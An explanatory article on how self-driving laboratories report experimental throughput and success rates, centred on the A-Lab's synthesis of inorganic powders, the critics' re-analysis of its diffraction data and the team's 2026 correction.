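# Experimental throughput and success rates of self-driving laboratories

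## What a self-driving laboratory does and what its figures count

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine the next ones. Researchers have built such laboratories in chemistry, materials science and biology, and have used them to look for better photocatalysts, improved solar cells and cheaper ways of making proteins. Reports on them tend to lead with how many experiments the machines ran in a day and what share of the intended products the laboratory made. The best-known case is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and later corrected this to 36 of 57. Such figures are relevant to how far AI could speed up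 sciences that depend on physical experiments.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces laboratory automation to drug screening, clinical analysis and factory quality control, which all need many closely related tests. *The evolution of Materials Acceleration Platforms* (Wagner, Berger and colleagues, 2021) dates the first laboratories with several linked devices and automatic sample handling to Masahide Sasaki's work at Kochi Medical School in Japan in the 1980s. Systems that also chose their next experiment came later. Two early ones, Adam and Eve, worked on yeast biology and drug screening respectively.

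### The loop

*Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the cycle with a toy problem, in which robots at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States match a shade of grey by mixing cyan, yellow, magenta and black dye. The software proposes a volume of each dye. A pipetting robot mixes them in a well, one of the 96 small cups in a plastic plate, and an arm carries the plate to a webcam. A program reads the colour from the photograph and calculates how far it is from the target grey. The software then picks the next mixtures by keeping the best one so far and adding averages of earlier mixtures, slightly altered copies, and some random new ones. The cycle repeats until the colour matches or the supplies run out.

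Working on one colour at a time, the robots mixed 128 colours in 8 hours and 12 minutes with no human help. The team also ran 128 colours in larger batches, up to 64 at once. Larger batches finished sooner but generally matched the target grey less well. With batches of 64, the software receives results only once before choosing the last 64 colours. Each batch size was run only once, and luck in the first guesses affected the results, but in general a laboratory can run more experiments per hour by giving its software fewer chances to learn from them.

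### Automation, autonomy and remote access

A laboratory is automated when machines do the work and autonomous when software decides what to do next. A screening line that works through a fixed list of 100,000 compounds is highly automated but not autonomous. In the reverse case, which Volk and Abolhasani (2024) call "piecewise" in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, an algorithm picks each experiment and a person carries instructions to the bench and data back. Above that they place semi-closed-loop systems, where people still do some steps, such as taking measurements or resetting the equipment, and closed-loop systems, where people don't have to do any. They rank machines that set their own scientific goals highest, but knew of none in 2024.

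Other authors use different scales, and their labels are not interchangeable. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) uses five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars and places the A-Lab at level IV, high autonomy. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places the same laboratory at level 5, full autonomy. Researchers gave the A-Lab its list of targets, so it could not rank above closed-loop on Volk and Abolhasani's scale. The word "autonomous" in a title is therefore a poor guide to how much people did. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, judge that most self-driving laboratories now in use are at the lower levels of autonomy.

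A cloud laboratory is a shared laboratory where users submit experiments remotely and machines and technicians carry them out. Either a person or a program may choose the experiments. The commercial Emerald Cloud Lab accepts experiments as code, and *LAP* (2026) notes that Coscientist, an agent built on language models, has sent it work. A cloud laboratory and a program together form a self-driving laboratory when the program chooses the experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did this with GPT-5. The model designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston made and measured them, and the model used the data to design the next round. Ginkgo's staff still prepared and loaded the reagents, and they reworked some of the stock solutions when the early results were too noisy.

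### What counts as one experiment

Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time, but laboratories count different things as an experiment. At Argonne, an experiment was one dye mixture, finished in about four minutes. The A-Lab counts each recipe as one experiment, which involves weighing and mixing powders, holding them at high temperature for four hours, then cooling, grinding and measuring them.

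Even within one project the unit can slide. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the Ginkgo work in detail. A plate there has 384 wells. It held 78 different mixtures in four wells each, and standards and controls took up other wells. In the project's software, "experiment" means the whole plate. Six months of work thus came to 480 experiments by that count, to 29,527 if one counts distinct mixtures, and to roughly 118,000 if one counts wells and assumes that every mixture had its four copies. Per day, that is between two and three, about 160, or about 650. (The company's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the same project.)

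These counts don't measure how long one experiment takes or how often the software could use new results. The protein mixtures had a planned incubation of 20 hours, and the daily numbers are high because hundreds of wells incubate at the same time. All those mixtures were tested in six rounds, and GPT-5 designed the first without any results to go on. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) defines a separate measure, the acceleration factor, which compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result, regardless of how long those experiments take.

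### Demonstrated and calculated rates

A laboratory can report the rate it achieved in a real run or the rate its equipment would allow without faults or waiting. Volk and Abolhasani ask authors to give both. In one of their systems, which runs reactions in tiny droplets, the instruments could take 1,200 measurements an hour, but the slower reactions limited the actual rate to about 100. The two numbers also count different things, since an instrument that leaves a sample intact can measure it many times.

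ScatterLab makes gold nanoparticles and measures them at a synchrotron (a large X-ray source). *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) gives a demonstrated time of 44 minutes per sample and a theoretical time of 17 minutes, based on cycles without problems. Over 24 hours, that would be 33 or 85 samples. But the longest run without human help was seven samples, or about five hours, so even 33 a day would be an extrapolation. The theoretical limit for such a run was near 500 samples, the point at which the waste container fills up.

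For the calculated maximum there is a simple rule. When batches follow one another through a row of stations, the slowest station sets the rate for the whole row:

throughput = (samples per batch × parallel machines) ÷ cycle time

with all three quantities taken at that slowest station. Wagner and colleagues work this through for AMANDA, their platform in Germany, whose first production line makes and tests small organic solar cells. The line coats squares of glass with thin films, adds the top electrode in an evaporator, and measures the finished cells. It has about 150 devices but one evaporator, which needs 42 minutes per batch. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the line can finish at most 34 batches. Each batch can hold eight glass samples, and each sample usually carries six cells.

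| How the line runs | Batches | Samples | Solar cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical workday, as actually run | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Eight-hour day with better scheduling (calculated) | 9 | 72 | 432 |
| 24 hours without a stop (calculated) | 34 | 272 | 1,632 |

The abstract of the AMANDA paper gives a throughput of "up to 272 device variations per day". A later review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, gives 216 devices per workday. The first figure is the number of glass samples in a calculated day of non-stop running, while the second is the number of cells in an ordinary working day. Counted in samples, the calculated maximum is more than seven times the line's typical daily output. A faster pipetting robot would not raise this maximum, but Wagner and colleagues estimate that evaporating several batches at once would raise it to about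 500 samples a day.

The rule applies only when a new batch can enter before the last one leaves. It does not apply to a loop that runs one experiment at a time, because the software needs each result before it can choose the next experiment, so every step adds to the wait. In the Argonne run, each colour took about 2.4 minutes of mixing and 1.4 minutes of moving plates. A second pipetting robot would not have shortened that search, though it could have been used for another search in parallel.

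Failures also complicate the count. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, say throughput reports should state the batch duration, the number of parallel devices, and the overhead from failed attempts and retries. AMANDA's reference samples give a sense of the failure rate in a reliable system. The line made 114 cells to the same specification over three months, and 105 of them worked.

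### Two success rates

The success rate of a laboratory that tries to make particular compounds depends on whether it is calculated per target or per recipe. A target is a compound the laboratory is asked to make, and a recipe is one set of starting materials and heating conditions tried for it. The success rate per target is the share of targets made by at least one recipe. The success rate per recipe is the share of all recipes tested that produced their target.

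A hypothetical laboratory has ten targets and tries up to ten recipes for each, stopping at the first that works. Four targets succeed with the first recipe, four succeed only with the tenth, and two never succeed. The laboratory has made eight of its ten targets, a success rate of 80% per target. It has tested 4 + 40 + 20 = 64 recipes, of which eight worked, so its success rate per recipe is 12.5%. If it had tried only one recipe per target, both rates would have been 40%. Allowing up to ten recipes doubled the rate per target and cut the rate per recipe by more than two thirds, although the software was equally good at picking recipes in both cases.

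The first rate matters to someone who wants the compound, and the second to someone who wants to know how well the software predicts chemistry. At the A-Lab, the rates were 63% and 30% after the correction.

### How chemists make, predict and identify a powder

The A-Lab makes compounds by solid-state synthesis. It mixes two or more starting powders, called precursors, and heats them in a furnace, where atoms migrate between the grains and form new compounds. Atoms move slowly through solids, so this takes hours at high temperature, and chemists often regrind the product and heat it again. The powders tend to react two at a time, forming intermediate compounds before the target. If an intermediate is very stable, little energy remains to drive the last step, and the reaction can stop before reaching the target. Two recipes with the same overall composition can therefore yield different products.

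To find targets worth trying, researchers calculate which compounds should be stable, usually with density functional theory, an approximation in quantum mechanics that gives the energy of a proposed crystal at absolute zero. To be stable, a compound must have a lower energy than every mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition. For example, if elements A and B have an energy of zero and the compound AB has −1.0 electronvolts per atom, a mixture of A and AB with three atoms of A to one of B has −0.5. A proposed compound A₃B at −0.4 lies 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that mixture and could release energy by splitting into it. On a plot of energy against composition, the convex hull is the lowest line joining the stable compounds. Compounds on the hull are calculated to be stable at absolute zero, and a compound's height above it measures how unstable the compound is.

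Szymanski and colleagues chose only targets on the hull or less than 0.01 electronvolts per atom above it. The calculation can be wrong by far more than that. LaMnO₃, which chemists make routinely, comes out 0.12 electronvolts per atom above the hull. The calculation also treats every crystal as ordered, with each element on its own sites, so it leaves out compositional disorder, where different elements share the same kind of site at random.

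The furnace produces a powder, often a mixture. The A-Lab identifies it by powder X-ray diffraction, which measures how the powder scatters X-rays at different angles. Regular layers of atoms scatter strongly only at certain angles, so each crystalline compound produces its own series of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the repeat distances in the crystal, and their heights depend largely on which atoms sit where. A mixture gives the sum of its components' patterns. Glassy material gives no sharp peaks and is easy to miss. Compounds with the same arrangement of atoms and similar spacings give patterns that are hard to tell apart, especially if their elements scatter X-rays about equally.

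Rietveld refinement uses such a pattern to estimate how much of each compound is in the product. An analyst or a program lists the crystal structures that may be present and calculates the pattern they would produce together. The refinement then adjusts the model, including the atomic spacings, the peak shapes and the amount of each compound, until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The resulting amounts give the yield, which is the target's share of the product by weight. But the procedure can only divide the pattern among the listed structures. If the list omits a compound that is present and includes a target that resembles it, the fit may look good even though weight attributed to the target belongs to the omitted compound.

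## How the A-Lab ran about 350 experiments in 17 days

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 targets. After outside chemists questioned the evidence, they issued a corrected version, which replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in the title and reports 353 recipes tested. By the corrected count, the laboratory made 36 of 57 targets and failed to make 17, and the diffraction patterns for the other four were inconclusive.

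### Choosing the 57 targets

The team started from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. They selected compounds that were on or very near the convex hull and had no entry in the main database of experimentally determined structures. They removed compounds of only one or two elements and any containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. They also removed classes that are hard to handle, such as sulfides, and compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates.

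The A-Lab handles its samples in open air, so the team next calculated which of the 432 candidates would withstand oxygen, carbon dioxide and water vapour between 600 and 1,100 °C. They found 146, then picked by hand the 57 whose precursors they could readily get.

The 63% success rate therefore applies to the 57 targets that best suited the equipment, about an eighth of the original candidates. It doesn't apply to the other 375, still less to predicted materials in general. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it, but nearly all 57 were calculated to be stable, so there was little variation to test.

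### From recipe to diffraction pattern

For each of the 57 targets, a model trained on 33,343 published syntheses generated up to five recipes. The first combined the most common precursor for each element, and the others adapted the precursors of known compounds that resemble the target. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the model generated four recipes, each with a calcium source, an iron oxide and an ammonium phosphate.

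A second model predicted the best temperature for each recipe. The A-Lab averaged these predictions for each target and rounded the result to the nearest 100 °C so that all the recipes for that target could share a furnace. Some recipes therefore ran at a temperature other than the one predicted for them. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes the same rounding in newer A-Lab experiments, also to allow heating in batches.

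A machine weighs the powders into a plastic vial and mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes. It transfers the slurry to a ceramic crucible and dries it, and a robot arm carries the crucible to one of four furnaces, each holding eight samples. The furnace warms slowly to 300 °C, which gives phosphate precursors time to react before they evaporate, then heats faster to the chosen temperature and holds it for four hours. After the samples cool, another arm takes them to be ground to powder, then loads them one at a time into the diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

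A neural network identifies the compounds in each pattern. The team trains a separate version for each target, using patterns simulated from known compounds that contain the same elements and from the target's predicted structure. A second program then estimates the yield by Rietveld refinement. If the yield exceeds 50%, the search for that target ends. Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposes more recipes.

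### How ARROWS3 chooses the next recipe

ARROWS3 tries to find the step at which a failed reaction stalled. It first repeats the recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower, to detect the intermediate compounds before they react further. It infers from the products which pairs of powders reacted and stores those reactions in a database that covers all the targets. It then calculates the remaining driving force, which is the energy per atom that the intermediates would release by turning into the target. New recipes avoid pairs of powders known to leave little driving force. The algorithm tests these recipes at temperatures that rise in steps of 100 °C, up to the temperature of the original recipe.

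The search for CaFe₂P₂O₉ took five rounds. A to F in the table are different sets of precursors.

| Round | Precursor sets | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1,100 °C | Glassy samples with little of the target |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 800 °C | Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ in all four |
| 3 | E, F | 800 °C | E much as before; F had peaks that matched no known compound |
| 4 | E, F | 900 °C | E little changed; F contained CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ |
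| 5 | F | 1,000 °C | 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉ |

A synthesis that forms Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄ stalls, because turning them into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, whereas the reaction of CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ with calcium oxide would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom. Set F differed from set B only in its iron oxide, which was Fe₃O₄ instead of Fe₂O₃.

ARROWS3 picked E and F because the A-Lab had not yet tested how their iron oxides react with their phosphates, so nothing in the database ruled them out. It did not predict the useful intermediate. One of the two sets worked. Szymanski and colleagues then stopped the search and describe no test of the other sets at 1,000 °C, so part of the improvement may have come from the temperature. The different products at 900 °C are better evidence that the choice of iron oxide mattered.

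The database also saves experiments. If two sets of precursors give the same intermediates at low temperature, ARROWS3 assumes they will give the same products at higher temperatures and continues with only one of them. CaTiNiP₂O₉ had 18 possible sets and four temperatures, or 72 recipes. The algorithm dropped 24 of these recipes immediately, because calcium hydroxide was already known to turn into calcium oxide, another precursor on the list. The remaining sets all led to one of two groups of intermediates. Neither group reacted further, so the A-Lab stopped work on the target without testing most of the 72 recipes.

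In *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues tested ARROWS3 on the superconductor YBCO, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. They ran all 188 combinations of 47 precursor sets and four temperatures, and ten gave a pure product. ARROWS3 needed 87 experiments to find all ten, while two standard optimisation algorithms needed averages of 164 and 167. Those two were at a disadvantage because they received the precursors only as labels, with no chemical information. They did hardly better than testing in random order, which would take about 172 experiments on average. The result is good evidence that chemical knowledge helps the search, but the test did not include a chemist choosing the recipes.

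### What limited the rate

The A-Lab ran 353 recipes in 17 days, an average of about 21 a day. Its four furnaces hold 32 samples in total, so on an average day it heated fewer samples than the furnaces could hold at once.

The published heating times give a rough maximum for throughput. For a target that needs 1,000 °C, heating from room temperature to 300 °C at 2 °C a minute takes 2.3 hours, heating from 300 °C to 1,000 °C at 15 °C a minute takes 0.8 hours, and the hold takes four hours. That makes 7.1 hours before cooling starts. The furnaces then cool unaided to 100 °C. Szymanski and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but it is probably several hours, and the table uses five.

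| Step | Time | Samples at once | Most samples per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, if cooling took no time | 7.1 hours | 32 | 109 |
| Heating, with five hours of cooling | 12.1 hours | 32 | 64 |
| Diffraction, scan only | 8 minutes | 1 | 180 |

Diffraction would be slower than heating only if handling added more than about 14 minutes to each scan, so heating is probably the limit. How people have used the laboratory also suggests this. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the A-Lab's control software, lists a common procedure in which staff heat samples in furnaces outside the automated line "for higher throughput".

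Even so, the furnaces could probably have heated about three times as many samples as they did. One reason is that they often run partly empty because samples that need different heating programmes can't share a furnace. The A-Lab's records in the AlabOS paper show 2,818 samples ground after 505 heating runs, or fewer than six per run. Another is that ARROWS3 has to wait for results. The five rounds for CaFe₂P₂O₉ needed about 35 hours of heating, plus cooling, and the last round had only one sample.

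A shorter hold would increase throughput, but four hours is already brief for this kind of chemistry. In one ARROWS3 test, an eight-hour hold raised the yield of a sodium compound from 62% to 94%. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a related laboratory for air-sensitive powders, A-Lab GPSS, which holds its samples for 12 hours, so each furnace finishes fewer than two batches a day.

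Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) gives a much higher rate for the A-Lab, 100 to 200 samples a day with eight furnaces. The 17-day run used four furnaces, and doubling its rate would give only 42 samples a day. Four furnaces could have reached 100 a day only if they had cooled in a little over half an hour. Over a year and a half, according to Fei and colleagues, the A-Lab processed about 3,500 samples, or six to seven a day. Users submitted 149 samples on the busiest day, but the A-Lab did not necessarily finish them that day.

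### What people still did

Szymanski and colleagues describe the run as needing "minimal human intervention". Before it began, people chose the targets and loaded the vials, crucibles and bottles of powder. During a run, they refill powders and clean the diffractometer's sample holders when the clean ones run out. They also analyse patterns by hand when the automated refinement fits poorly.

People also step in when a fault interrupts a task, such as a robot arm failing to pick up a crucible. The affected task waits for them, but the other stations keep working. Szymanski and colleagues call these faults exceptions and report an average exception rate of 3.9% over 1.5 years and 2,455 samples. Mechanical problems caused 89% of the exceptions. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of samples.

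The 3.9% refers to tasks, and each sample goes through several. Fei and colleagues report that faults affected 1.2% of powder-weighing tasks and between 4% and 5% of heating, grinding and diffraction tasks. If faults are independent, about one sample in seven is affected by at least one. At 21 samples a day, that would mean roughly two interruptions, since samples in the same furnace share a heating task. This is a modest amount of work for a staffed laboratory, but a fault at night can hold up a station for hours. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a graduate student gets an alert when the robots can't recover, and can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed.

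### Why 30% of recipes gave 63% of targets

The A-Lab made 63% of its targets, but only 30% of its recipes worked. It tested about six recipes per target (353 ÷ 57 = 6.2). If every recipe had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in six tries would be

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

At that rate the A-Lab would have made about 50 of its 57 targets. It made only 36, probably because successes clustered. Some targets were easy and several of their recipes worked, while for others nearly every recipe failed. About 106 recipes worked in all, or three for each target made. Recipes for the same target also tend to fail together. For example, the first four for CaFe₂P₂O₉ all led to the same dead end.

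The comparison is rough because the number of tries depended on the results. ARROWS3 kept proposing recipes for targets that had failed, so hard targets got more recipes and lowered the overall success rate per recipe. Uneven numbers of tries also lower the expected success rate per target. If half the targets had three tries and the other half nine, the same 30% chance per try would give 81% instead of 88%. That is still well above 63%, so clustering probably accounts for most of the gap.

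The A-Lab made most of its successful targets without learning from its own results. Recipes from the models trained on published syntheses produced 30 of the 36, which alone would have been a success rate of 53% across the 57 targets attempted. ARROWS3 added the other six. The literature models could supply at most 285 recipes (five for each target), so ARROWS3 must have used at least 68 experiments, or more than 11 for each target it added. These were the harder targets, so they would be expected to need more experiments.

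ARROWS3 also raised the yield of three targets that earlier recipes had produced in small amounts. Those three seem to be among the 30 credited to the literature models, even though their initial yields were too low to end the search. The 63% success rate therefore appears to count any target present in the product, even at a yield of 50% or less. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many of the successful samples contained prominent by-products.

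### The 17 targets not made

Szymanski and colleagues sort the failures by cause:

| Cause | Targets |
|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 |
| Errors in the calculated stability | 3 |
| A precursor that evaporated | 1 |
| A product that turned to glass | 1 |
| A target already calculated to be slightly unstable | 1 |

The evidence for the evaporating precursor is direct, because the team measured the product and found little more than half the expected proportion of phosphorus. The evidence for the slow reactions is weaker. All 11 targets had a step with a driving force of about 50 millielectronvolts per atom or less. The team tried the usual remedies by hand, heating six mixtures to higher temperatures and regrinding and reheating the other five, but only two of the 11 targets formed. Ca₂Ti₃O₈, with a driving force of 7 millielectronvolts, showed no obvious change after another day of heating.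 Some of these compounds may need still longer, but others may not be stable at all, since errors in the calculations can be larger than such small driving forces.

Szymanski and colleagues also give two higher success rates. Adding the two targets made by hand, which was work the A-Lab could not do itself, brings the total to 38 of 57, or 67%. Also leaving out the three targets with suspect calculations, after they had failed, makes it 38 of 54, or 70%.

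## Whether the A-Lab made the compounds it reported

These success rates all depend on the A-Lab having identified its products correctly. According to Chemistry World (2024), Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, challenged the identifications on X soon after the paper appeared in November 2023. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, then suggested they collaborate on a fuller analysis. They and five colleagues published it in March 2024, concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their most common objection concerns compositional disorder.

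### Why a known compound can look new

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium randomly fill a regular grid of equivalent sites. In an ordered crystal with the same formula, each metal would have its own sites. The atoms could sit in almost the same positions in both crystals, but the ordered one would have less symmetry and often a longer repeat distance. Ordering can also change a compound's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

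*Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026) reports that nearly half of experimentally determined structures have some disorder, based on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of such structures. Computed databases list ordered structures because density functional theory needs a whole atom at every position and cannot handle a site that is 75% magnesium and 25% nickel. Researchers can approximate disorder by calculating many arrangements or one very large repeating unit, but this takes far more computing time.

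The A-Lab's targets had no matching entries in the ICSD, but an ordered compound can lack an entry because chemists have only made its disordered form. A laboratory that tries to make the ordered form may then produce the known disordered one instead of a new compound, especially in a hot furnace, because heat favours random arrangements of atoms.

### How the critics re-examined the patterns

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 compounds that the original paper reported as made, 41 by the A-Lab and two by hand. They worked from the published diffraction plots. Their software had trouble picking out the dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the calculated and difference curves and added them to reconstruct the measured patterns. They then ran Rietveld refinements on the results,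 using the same program as the A-Lab but starting from known compounds.

The critics worked from digitised plots, which are less accurate than the original data, and had to estimate the peak shapes. They do not call their fits definitive. They published new fits for 11 of the 43 compounds. For most of the others, they compared the peaks with those of known compounds or pointed out faults in the original fits.

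Their tally of errors covers 36 compounds, those that the A-Lab team had reported as more than half of the product. (These are not the same 36 as in the corrected paper. They include the two compounds made by hand and leave out seven with lower yields.)

| Error | Compounds, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
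| The target is ordered, a disordered version is known, and nothing shows ordering | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Some compounds have several errors, and 35 of the 36 have at least one.

A very poor fit leaves the identity and yield of the target in doubt. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's fit left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with two unreacted starting powders and two known compounds. One of the known compounds has the same composition as the target, with zirconium and tin disordered, but it makes up only 21% of the product by weight. By this analysis, the A-Lab missed its own 50% yield threshold even if the disordered version counts as the target.

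### Where diffraction can detect ordering and where it can't

X-ray diffraction can clearly show whether Mg₃NiO₄ has the predicted structure, in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites. Nickel has more than twice as many electrons as magnesium and scatters X-rays more strongly, so this ordering should produce an extra peak near 21°. If the metals are mixed at random, every metal site is the same on average, and the waves that would form this peak cancel out. The measured pattern has no such peak. The A-Lab team's fit also used a disordered structure rather than the predicted one.

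The product did have the right composition. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in a wide range of proportions, and the repeat distance of the mixture changes roughly in line with its composition. With 4.214 ångströms for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide, a mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should have

0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 ångströms

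The A-Lab team's structure file gives 4.203. The powder was therefore almost certainly a magnesium–nickel oxide with the intended formula, Mg₃NiO₄, but without the predicted ordering. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades, and the corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues cites a 1992 report on this exact composition. Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two compounds made by hand, so it never counted towards the A-Lab's 41.

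Diffraction is much less help with five pyrochlores, oxides in which lead fills one kind of site and antimony shares the other with iron, indium, hafnium, tin or zirconium. Chemists reported disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986, whereas the Materials Project predicts ordered ones. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so the calculated diffraction patterns for the ordered and disordered tin compounds are almost identical. Leeman and colleagues fitted the measured pattern for the tin sample well with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide.

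The critics list both cases as "no evidence for cation ordering", but the evidence against ordering is stronger for Mg₃NiO₄, where the missing peak counts against the predicted structure. For the tin compound, the pattern fits either structure, and the critics prefer the known one because it explains the data without a new compound. This is a sensible rule for judging a claim of discovery, but it doesn't prove that the ordered compound was absent. Chemists would need another technique to settle that, such as neutron diffraction, which can sometimes distinguish elements that scatter X-rays similarly.

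Ordering in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ should produce a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10° and would have missed it.

### Why the critics counted no new compounds

CaFe₂P₂O₉, which the A-Lab made after five rounds of experiments, is the only compound without an error in the critics' table. Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab seems to have made it as predicted, but they do not count it as new because mineralogists described it in 2023 as the mineral crocobelonite.

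The critics also accept MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, despite poor fits, because other researchers had already shown that these compounds exist. That brings the total to three of 58 targets, or 5%, none of which were new when the A-Lab paper came out. This count slightly overstates the A-Lab's success, since people made Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ by hand. But it also omits MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which the critics' table marks as correctly identified and already known.

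The count of zero new compounds depends partly on the cut-off date. Szymanski and colleagues say the report on crocobelonite appeared after they had submitted their paper. If the cut-off were the submission date, CaFe₂P₂O₉ could count as new, bringing the total to one, compared with the 41 "novel" compounds in the original abstract.

### The first reply

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's two leaders, answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

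This is a reasonable defence of rough automated fits, but it doesn't answer the objection about ordering, because even a perfect refinement could not distinguish the ordered tin compounds from the disordered ones. Fit quality also matters for the headline result, since a laboratory that misidentifies its products will miscount its successes and draw the wrong conclusions from its experiments.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not one of the critics, told Chemistry World that the approach was "very interesting" and deserved a prominent publication. But she agreed with the main criticism, saying that many of the A-Lab's products had identical diffraction patterns because they were variants of the same compound with some elements substituted. The software treated each new composition as a new compound. She thought the method would currently suit molecular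 compounds better, because a change in composition usually alters their crystal structure in obvious ways. For inorganic solids, she said, a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the laboratory had made.

### The 2026 correction

Nature published the *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "novel" to describe compounds new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ from the results because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, which left 40 reported successes. They refitted the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36, but diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

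The explanation of "novel" is hard to reconcile with the original text. Szymanski and colleagues wrote there that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets, which is a claim about science as a whole. The corrected paper drops this claim and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

The team did not accept that most of the products were misidentified. Szymanski and colleagues say that, for each of the 36, they could fit the diffraction pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This answers the complaint about very poor fits more directly than Ceder's first reply did, and unlike the critics, the team had the original data. But the critics had also asked for direct chemical analysis, and the paper describes none for the 36 products. Where the team suspected a mixed composition,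 they estimated the composition from the atomic spacings.

The dispute over ordering is now mainly about what should count as success. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. The original team had already used disordered structures for some targets that fitted poorly, but the corrected paper states the rule openly for all targets. Leeman and colleagues had rejected this view before the correction, arguing that ordered and disordered compounds can have very different properties.

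The team's definition is defensible for testing whether software can find a recipe that combines certain elements in a certain type of crystal, but it is too loose for testing whether a predicted new material exists, because the prediction was for the ordered structure.

The definition also affects how much of the critique still applies. The critics' table lists 24 compounds with no evidence of ordering, and 16 of them do not have a very poor fit. Many of these 16 would count as successes under the team's rule, but some would remain in doubt. For example, the calculated pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate. The critics say the team would need a chemical analysis, careful measurements of the peak heights, or another technique such as neutron diffraction to confirm that any calcium entered the crystal.

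The critics do not appear to have published a response to the correction.

### The success rate under different definitions

The correction lowered all the main figures:

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets made by the A-Lab | 41 of 58 (71%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Targets made, including two made by hand | 43 of 58 (74%) | 38 of 57 (67%) |
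| The same, leaving out three targets with suspect calculations | 43 of 55 (78%) | 38 of 54 (70%) |

The number of successful recipes fell by about 24, although only five targets dropped out of the count. This suggests that the A-Lab had recorded nearly every recipe for those five as a success.

The differences between definitions are much larger than the effect of the correction:

| What counts as a success | Rate |
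|---|---|
| The target is present, ordered or disordered (corrected paper) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| The target is more than half of the product (original analysis) | 34 of 58 (59%) |
| The critics accept that the target was made as predicted | 3 of 58 (5%) |
| The critics also accept that it was new to science | 0 of 58 |

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab team originally classified 36 compounds as having yields above 50%. Excluding the two made by hand gives the figure of 34. The corrected supplement doesn't list yields by target. If the yields did not otherwise change, removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ leaves 33, and removing the inconclusive targets could lower this to 29. The rate would then be 51% to 58% of the 57 targets.

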